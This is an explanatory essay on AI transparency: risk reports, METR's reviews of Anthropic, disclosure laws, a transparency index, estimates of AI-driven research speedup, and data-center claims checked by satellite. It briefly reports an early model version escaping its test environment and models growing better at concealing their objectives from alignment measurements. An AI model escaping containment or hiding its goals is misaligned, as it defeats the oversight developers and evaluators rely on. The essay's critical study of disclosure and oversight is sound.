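Each system card covers a single model. A safety policy sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. A risk report assesses how much danger a company's models pose together, including any that it uses only internally.

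Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has required risk reports since February 2026, and they appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In its 186-page August report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2," which was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 and had no planned release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models (ones that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low."

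Company accounts follow external rules, so a reader can compare Microsoft's revenue with Meta's, but safety documents have no common format. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and tests, and can change them. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect in July 2026, was the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the February version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not provide the required safeguards. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but a company could not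 change how it defines revenue for a similar reason.

Safety documents usually have no auditor either. The closest Anthropic has had is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and the survey. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Anthropic had also removed an appendix from the published version.

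METR reviewed the August report in two parts and published its view of the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic had the risk level right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these suggested that the company monitored its models less well than the published evidence implied.

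### What one system card contains

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, mainly so they could find and fix security flaws. Most outsiders could not test the model, so its April 2026 system card was their main source of information about it.

Most of the card's 240-plus pages cover what the model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic reported that the model solved 93.9% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The card also includes results on biology, hacking and mathematics, and describes cases in which early versions misbehaved. One of them escaped the restricted environment where researchers were testing it.

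Training data gets much less space. Anthropic described its training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It did not list the datasets or give their sizes.

The 240-page card gives no figures for training compute. Anthropic left out the number of operations, the number and type of chips, how long training took and what it cost, so a reader could not use the card to tell whether the company had kept to a limit on training compute.

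The card gives more detail about use inside the company. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, six weeks before the card came out, and those surveyed estimated that it made them roughly four times as productive. Staff can therefore use a model for research for weeks before outsiders know it exists.

Anthropic had not released Model 2, so there was no system card for it. The public learned of it from the August risk report, which described the company's models as of July 15, a month before publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, compares two of the results. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general index of ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates to about a month of progress.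 He suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and left out some general skills. If so, a general score would be a poor guide to how much an unreleased model speeds up research, and the result on the research test matters more.

### What the law requires, and who sees it

Until recently, all of this was voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes some of it compulsory for companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations. That much compute would cost about $175 million at the rent and efficiency assumed earlier for a $100 million training run. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With every new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and any part that outside evaluators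 played.

A developer doesn't have to include its training compute in either document. But complying reveals a lower bound, because the law covers only developers that have started at least one training run above 10^26 operations.

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model used only internally, like Model 2, doesn't need one. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Outsiders cannot obtain these submissions under the state's public records law. From 2027, the office is to publish an annual summary of the incidents without identifying the companies.

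New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. Providers give this documentation on request to the EU's AI Office or national authorities, which must protect trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training data, which names the larger websites the provider collected text from but does not list individual works.

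Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Most of the leading Western developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each of these models. They need to publish a summary only if that would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

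| Law | Status in December 2026 | Public | Only for authorities | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; report with each new model | Assessments of internal use; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California's | Incident reports, among others | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
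| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Summary of training data | Training compute; energy use; incident reports | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Training compute and internal use, the facts most useful for monitoring an agreement, go to officials, who can compare them with a developer's public statements. Researchers and journalists can't make this comparison, and may not know when an official has found a discrepancy.

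Outsiders can still compare the published documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high," and the group argued that under OpenAI's own framework this rating called for safeguards against misalignment, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general, the only official who can enforce the law, would not tell Fortune whether there was an investigation.

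Since 2026, a developer that ignores its own policy may be breaking the law as well as a promise. It can reduce that legal risk by keeping its stricter promises out of the document it uses to comply. Anthropic, for example, says it addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so failing to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate the law.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The maximum fine for one violation is small next to the companies' revenue. Anthropic took in about $128,000 a minute in the third quarter of 2026, and would earn that much in under eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter, but the Commission had been able to impose it for only four months.

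### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, which cover how it built its main model, what the model is like and how people use it. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough. Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published the third edition in December 2025.

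| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The average rose by 21 points and then fell by 17. Some of the fall reflects harder questions, which the researchers added in 2025, about how companies acquire data and monitor use. The researchers also scored a different group of companies, which included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The new questions alone don't explain Meta's drop of 29 points, since Amazon faced the same questions and lost only two points.

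Training data, training compute and what happens after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about energy use, carbon emissions and water. Energy figures would help readers estimate compute, as the conversion of OpenAI's gigawatts into chips showed.

IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all of the questions and stay in business, but IBM doesn't train the most capable models. The researchers suggest that the large American developers do enough to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The index also measures only whether a company has disclosed something, so a false figure for training compute would earn the same point as a true one.

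### How far AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's safety documents and its prospectus both cover how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, so readers can compare them directly. If AI systems can do much of the work of improving their successors, AI's abilities might grow faster than companies or governments can respond.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for how much automation speeds up AI progress. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the usual rate of progress. The baseline is progress before AI contributed much, including the fastest sustained stretch, over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as hiring or more chips.

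Twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one year. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company uses three times as much compute and gets three times as much out of each unit. Then

ordinary year = 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute

year at double the rate = 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective compute

If progress runs at *r* times the usual rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 9^*r* in a year, so small differences in *r* matter a great deal. An *r* of 1.3 would give a factor of about 17, and an *r* of 3 would give 729.

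In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

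The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The material Anthropic withheld on both monitoring and the pace of research was less reassuring than what it published.

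METR made its own estimate by working inside Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models or ask to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that it gave METR more access than METR had expected.

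The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

acceleration = yearly rise since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about how to do the analysis, and other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

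Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the figure was about 1.7 in a recent system card for Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and that newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. An outsider who followed only released models could still have argued that there had been a single jump, with no lasting change in pace.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified, gradable tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the causes add together, other factors alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate.

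These are judgments, and METR presents them that way. In polls, Anthropic staff gave a much larger number, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave the polls little weight, because a researcher who can prepare ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for chips to run them on.

Readers can't check much of what developers publish about their models and safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since someone worried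 about fast progress should not want to publish instructions for it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and the public can't tell which of them were necessary for safety.

METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An ordinary reader of a risk report gets no such guidance. But METR's position is weaker than a financial auditor's because it has no legal right to the records. It acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticized redactions. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

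Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between improving its models' abilities and working on their safety. Anthropic's filings don't give that split either.

### Investor liability and boilerplate

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR was finishing its work, and its statements changed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the pace of progress |
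|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report, public version | Significantly faster research, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | Risk report, private version | Central estimate just below two; plausibly above it |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| November 2 | First amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | About two times, with wide uncertainty |
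| November 10 | Later amendment | Anthropic has met its threshold |

Rijo identifies the November 2 warning as new, so the original October 26 prospectus did not contain it. Under Anthropic's policy, expecting a doubling is enough, and in the November 10 version the company explained that it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

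Investor liability arguably made Anthropic franker, because damages could reach the full $81.3 billion it raised. Buyers can sue over the prospectus as it stood when the SEC allowed the sale to go ahead, so the company had reason to keep correcting it until then. Its next risk report, by contrast, might not have come until February 2027.

The liability would also explain why the wording went from "may imminently meet" to "met." Once METR had published, Anthropic risked repeating Alphabet's mistake with Google+ of describing something that had already happened as a possibility. A plaintiff's lawyer could have quoted Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as Mowshowitz reports.

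But the timing doesn't separate the effect of securities law from the effect of METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, so it very probably knew the main conclusions before November 5 and perhaps before November 2. It might have changed its public position even without a share sale. METR supplied a specific claim and the share sale made that claim riskier to ignore, and either might have had less effect alone.

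Much of the rest of the prospectus is weaker evidence. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, treats this phrase as highly unusual for a company about to sell shares. But Anthropic had given similar warnings for years, and such a broad warning would protect it from lawsuits whether or not its models were dangerous. Nobody outside the company vouched for the warnings either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

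Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first version of the prospectus, found most of it repetitive. He thought that Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company, and noted that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly. He found it blunt in one place, where Anthropic told investors that its central business plan is to use its models to build better models, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Investors need to know how a company expects to make money, so a company may be franker in a prospectus about that ambition than about the dangers.

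Some of the risk factors are specific enough to be useful, and more specific than legal cover alone would require. Anthropic wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. It added that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result," according to Nolan. Anthropic's system cards depend on those measurements, so these statements are also a reason to trust the cards less.

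The sentence about the threshold was probably the most informative in any of the versions. It referred to a published definition, and readers could date it to within a few days by comparing amendments. But Anthropic did not say there how fast progress was or what evidence it had. Readers had to go to METR for a figure, and redactions limited what they could see of the evidence.

Crossing the threshold should lead to more disclosure, because the policy calls for risk reports on models this capable to be reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an external review but had not done so as of August. The next risk report will show whether reviewers can publish more of their evidence than METR could.

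## How accurate company statements have proved

The argument that AI is easier to follow than nuclear weapons depends on outsiders being able to trust or check what companies publish. Companies' past financial figures have mostly held up, but their claims about data centers and products have often been overstated or premature. Nearly all the known errors made a company look bigger or more advanced than it was, so they are a poor guide to how honest the same company would be about breaking a limit.

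### What stands behind a statement

A statement tends to be more reliable if somebody outside the company has to approve it and if the company pays when it turns out to be wrong. That gives a rough ranking, from most to least reliable:

| Kind of statement | What stands behind it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Audited past figures | An outside auditor; liability to investors | Super Micro, which builds AI servers, recorded some sales too early between 2015 and 2017 |
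| Unaudited quarterly figures | An auditor's review; the same liability | SpaceX's revenue from "Customer B" matched Anthropic's short-term compute bill |
| Signed contracts | The other party, who can sue | The SpaceX–Anthropic price was right when SpaceX published it and out of date within months |
| Forecasts to investors | Little, because of the safe harbor | Three hyperscalers spent 16% to 28% more in 2025 than they had forecast |
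| Press releases | Usually only the general ban on fraud | A developer in the United Arab Emirates announced finished steelwork about four months early |
| Executives' posts | The same ban, often without a lawyer's review | Elon Musk announced a one-gigawatt data center that had about a fifth of that power |

Even audited accounts contain errors. Super Micro paid the SEC $17.5 million in 2020 after counting revenue for goods that were still in warehouses. The goods existed, but the company had recorded the revenue too early.

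The more accurate kinds of company statement tend to contain less of what someone following AI wants to know. Audited accounts give dollar amounts, while an executive's post may give the number of chips, the power capacity in megawatts and a date.

Securities law does apply to social media posts. In 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued. Musk and Tesla settled for $20 million each, and Tesla agreed to have a lawyer approve some of his posts. A jury later rejected an investor lawsuit over the same episode.

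### Ajman and Memphis from above

Outsiders can test claims about construction with satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a developer's announcements with dated images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates.

The developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on the 100-megawatt site. An image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion on August 22. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." Most readers would still have misunderstood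 the announcement.

Khazna also changed its opening date. In October 2024 it expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, although large data centers usually take 18 to 30 months to build. By April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase, which fits the progress in later images much better. A reader with only the press releases could not have told which statements were accurate and which were optimistic.

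According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 there by April 2025. xAI had not announced the extra turbines, and it began removing them after public complaints. It won approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

The photographs showed how many turbines there were, but not whether xAI was allowed to run them. The local health department had treated temporary turbines as exempt for up to a year. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found xAI had been running turbines in violation of federal law. SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, warned in its prospectus that injunctions or lost permits could hurt its AI business.

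Ordinary satellite images show only the outside of a building, not how many chips it holds, what type they are or whether they are running. An analyst can sometimes estimate the number of server racks from images taken before the roof went on. Small data centers often occupy ordinary buildings, and even a very large one can look too generic to find without a location to start from. Recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each, and clouds can spoil them. Heat-sensing satellites might eventually help show whether a site is running. SatVu, a British company, launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across.

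### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database explains how to turn such images into megawatts. Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips can run. Epoch counts the cooling units and their fans. It estimates what each unit can do from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and then calculates

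IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights. If Epoch knows which chips are inside, it can also calculate

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

where the 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

A data center with diesel generators or gas turbines normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often gives the number of planned generators and the power of each. Backup generators can often run the whole site, though this is less common at the biggest new sites. Company statements may add chip counts and opening dates. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates from different sources, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

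The cooling method can work very well. At a Google data center in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the water flow in a permit implied about 212. The method can also fail badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once got 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooler for another. The method doesn't yet work for Amazon's standard design because it has no obvious fans outside.

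Epoch reckons that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it estimates 500 megawatts, the true value is therefore probably between about 360 and 700. Epoch tuned its cooling model on some of the same sites it used to measure these errors, so the errors at new sites could be larger. The estimates are too coarse to catch a company that exaggerates by 10%, but they should catch one that exaggerates by a factor of four.

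The database also covers only part of the world's working AI compute. In early December 2026 it included about 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

### The gigawatt at Colossus 2

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2, xAI's newer data center in Memphis, was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. xAI had announced a $20 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier. It joined SpaceX in February, before SpaceX's share sale in June.

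Epoch replied two days later that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. The cooling capacity was only about 350 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

Figures from the company later showed that even 350 megawatts had been generous. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended prospectus, describes a first cluster at Colossus 2 with about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts, and a second with another 110,000 and 220 megawatts. Only the first was running in mid-January, by the timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The first cluster's figures also suggest where Musk's gigawatt came from:

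210 megawatts ÷ 110,000 processors ≈ 1.9 kilowatts per processor

550,000 processors × 1.9 kilowatts ≈ 1,050 megawatts

He seems to have announced the power that the site would need with 550,000 chips, when about a fifth of them were running.

Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's IT power at 239 megawatts in January 2026, 490 in early April and 946 in mid-June, and projects 1,531 for February 2027. On those figures, Musk's date for one gigawatt was at least five months early, and his April date for 1.5 gigawatts will have been about ten months early if the projection holds. Epoch was also too optimistic when it launched the database in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt in February 2026.

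Epoch's timeline depends more on SpaceX's own figures than it appears to. Its January, April and June estimates equal the company's figures for server power (210, 430 and about 830 megawatts) multiplied by 1.14. Epoch used satellite images to check that enough equipment was in place by each date. In June, the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, so an estimate from the images alone would be slightly lower than Epoch's 946 megawatts.

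SpaceX was more careful in the prospectus than Musk was on X, but not by much. It still called xAI the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. But it also disclosed that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together provided about 1.0 gigawatt, so a careful reader could see that neither site had a gigawatt on its own, which nobody could have learned from Musk's post. SpaceX calculated the figure by multiplying the number of installed GPUs by their power draw, and warned that it did not represent actual consumption. Adding the 430 megawatts of the two clusters at Colossus 2 to the 340 that Epoch estimates for Colossus 1 gives only 770. The remaining 230 or so may come from chips that SpaceX had installed but not yet switched on.

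SpaceX was less specific about construction costs in its public prospectus than in an earlier draft. The draft put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. In the public version, SpaceX wrote only that its costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks." It may have worried about liability for the number or wanted to keep it from rivals.

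Some of Musk's posts have been at least partly right. Epoch AI dates the arrival of 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1 to February 2025, roughly when he had said. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center in the world by November 2026, so his January post was wrong mainly about the date.

He made a similar claim on November 29, 2026, when he posted that a new grid connection would give Colossus 2 almost another gigawatt. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that would supply the power, had given no figure or date, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. Given the history, outsiders should probably treat the added power as a plan until the utility confirms it.

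### Forecasts of spending and chips

Forecasts of capital spending have been wrong in the other direction. The table compares what three hyperscalers forecast with what they spent. The early forecasts for Meta and Alphabet come from Fitzgerald's blog, Platformonomics (2025). Amazon's early forecast is four times the quarterly spending that its chief executive described as representative of 2025. The other figures come from Fitzgerald's scoreboards for the first and third quarters of 2026.

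| Company | Early forecast for 2025 | Actual 2025 | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $105 billion | $134.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | About $75 billion | $91.5 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72.2 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Amazon spent about 28% more than its forecast, Alphabet 22% more, and Meta 16% more than the middle of its range. Small differences in what Amazon counts may explain a little of its gap. Microsoft forecasts by financial year and changed its treatment of leases in 2026, so the same comparison would be less informative for Microsoft.

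Companies have less reason to exaggerate a cost than an achievement. Meta spent 44% of its 2025 revenue on capex, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and shareholders often worry that such spending won't earn a return. Companies probably find it easier to forecast low and raise the number later than to start high, so early forecasts in a boom are better read as a minimum than as a best guess.

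That rule may fail for 2026. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its forecast. The most it has spent in one quarter is $51.4 billion. Meta needs to spend at least $49 billion, and its record is $34.9 billion. If either company falls short, late deliveries could be the reason, as they were for Microsoft.

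Chip forecasts are harder to check because companies rarely report the outcome. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip ownership data, Meta planned in January 2024 to buy about 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year and bring its total computing power to the equivalent of 600,000, but never confirmed whether it did. Omdia estimates that Meta bought 224,000, about two-thirds of the planned number.

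Meta might have missed its target, or Omdia's estimate might be too low. Epoch AI also suggests that the mix of chips may have differed from the plan. Meta's accounts don't show which explanation is right. Its capex for 2024 was $39.2 billion, above the $30 billion to $37 billion it had forecast that February, so a shortage of money doesn't explain a shortfall in chips. A company risks little by announcing a plan if nobody can require it to report the result, and an outsider who treated Meta's plan as fact would have credited it with up to 116,000 chips it may never have owned.

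### Profit and the assumed life of servers

Profit is a poor guide to how many chips a company has, because it depends partly on how long the company expects its servers to last. Depreciation on $60 billion of servers is $10 billion a year over six years and $12 billion over five. Switching from six years to five therefore lowers the year's profit by $2 billion, even though the company has the same number of chips.

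In 2025, the hyperscalers Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of how long servers last in opposite directions, although they were buying similar hardware for similar purposes. Amazon cut its estimate for some servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of technology, particularly AI. It expected the change to lower its operating income for the year by about $700 million, according to the company statement that Fitzgerald quotes. Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years and expected the change to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

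The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that hyperscalers were overstating their profits by overestimating how long AI chips would last. Prices in 2026 gave some support to the companies' estimates. Anthropic agreed to pay about $5.30 an hour for each GPU at the two Colossus sites, where many of the chips were H100s from 2024, although a shortage explains part of that price.

For counting chips, cash capex is safer than profit because it doesn't depend on how long a company assumes its servers will last. But capex doesn't show when old servers leave service. Amazon retired some of its equipment early, which cost it about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's estimate of another $600 million for 2025. An outsider who only added up purchases would have missed these retirements.

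### False claims about AI that led to charges

American regulators and prosecutors have brought several cases over "AI washing," or exaggerating a company's use of AI. The main cases involve small firms, none of them a frontier developer.

Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, told clients that it used their personal data to improve its AI's predictions about companies. In 2021, SEC examiners found that Delphia had not built such a system. Delphia kept making similar claims and paid $225,000 in 2024. Global Predictions, a San Francisco adviser, paid $175,000 the same day over claims including that it was the "first regulated AI financial advisor."

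Presto Automation sold restaurants a system that it said took drive-through orders without human help. In fact, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere helped with more than 70% of orders. The public learned this largely through Presto's own filings. The SEC was already investigating when Presto disclosed the figure, and Bloomberg drew attention to it in late 2023.

The founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, allegedly invented customers and misrepresented how the company used AI. An investor became suspicious and confronted her. The founder of Nate, a shopping app, allegedly told investors that AI completed more than 90% of purchases without human help. Prosecutors say the real share was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines and Romania typed in the orders. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in 2022 that people were doing much of the work.

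In 2017 people were buying Nvidia's gaming chips to mine cryptocurrency, and Nvidia did not tell investors how much this was adding to its sales. It paid the SEC $5.5 million over the omission in 2022. Even accurate sales figures do not always show what customers do with chips, and the SEC may treat this information as material.

An obvious objection is that penalties of this size can't deter anybody. Setting them beside the money involved makes the objection look strong, at least for companies:

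| Company | Money involved | What the company paid the SEC | Criminal charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | About $60 million raised in 2022 | $225,000 | None |
| Presto | A Nasdaq listing in 2022 | Nothing, partly because it was short of money | None |
| Joonko | At least $21 million raised | – | Founder, with up to 20 years in prison for each main count |
| Nate | More than $42 million raised | – | Founder, with up to 20 years in prison for each count |
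| Nvidia | About $27 billion in revenue in the financial year before the fine | $5.5 million | None |

Delphia's fine was about 0.4% of what it had raised, and Nvidia's was about 0.02% of a year's revenue. Fines that small would give a company little reason to tell the truth, even if it were certain to get caught. But the founders of Joonko and Nate also risked prison, and lawsuits by investors can cost much more than a fine, as Alphabet's $350 million settlement over Google+ showed. The law as a whole therefore does give companies good reason to tell the truth, provided that somebody discovers the lie.

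In nearly all of these cases, people needed more than the company's accounts to discover the problem. Examiners could demand Delphia's records, Joonko's investor could question the founder, and reporters could talk to people who had worked with Nate. Presto is a partial exception, because the important number was in a public filing.

### When a company would rather look small

Khazna, Musk, Delphia, Presto, Joonko and Nate all had something to sell, whether shares, a product or a reputation for speed. A developer that had secretly exceeded a limit on compute would want to avoid attention, so it would understate the size of its training run or not mention the run. Cases of companies exaggerating to attract attention are therefore very weak evidence of how often companies would conceal something.

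Overstatements are also much easier to catch than understatements. Musk publicly gave the location of his gigawatt of capacity, and Epoch disputed the claim within two days. When a company never mentions a training run, outsiders have no announcement to check. Known errors would therefore lean toward overstatement even if companies understated things just as often.

China's DeepSeek shows how hard it is to verify a suspected understatement. In a December 2024 paper on its V3 model, the company reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and put the cost of the main training at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Some outside analysts believe it had many more chips. American export controls give it a reason not to disclose any others, and it files no public accounts that outsiders could use to check its figures.

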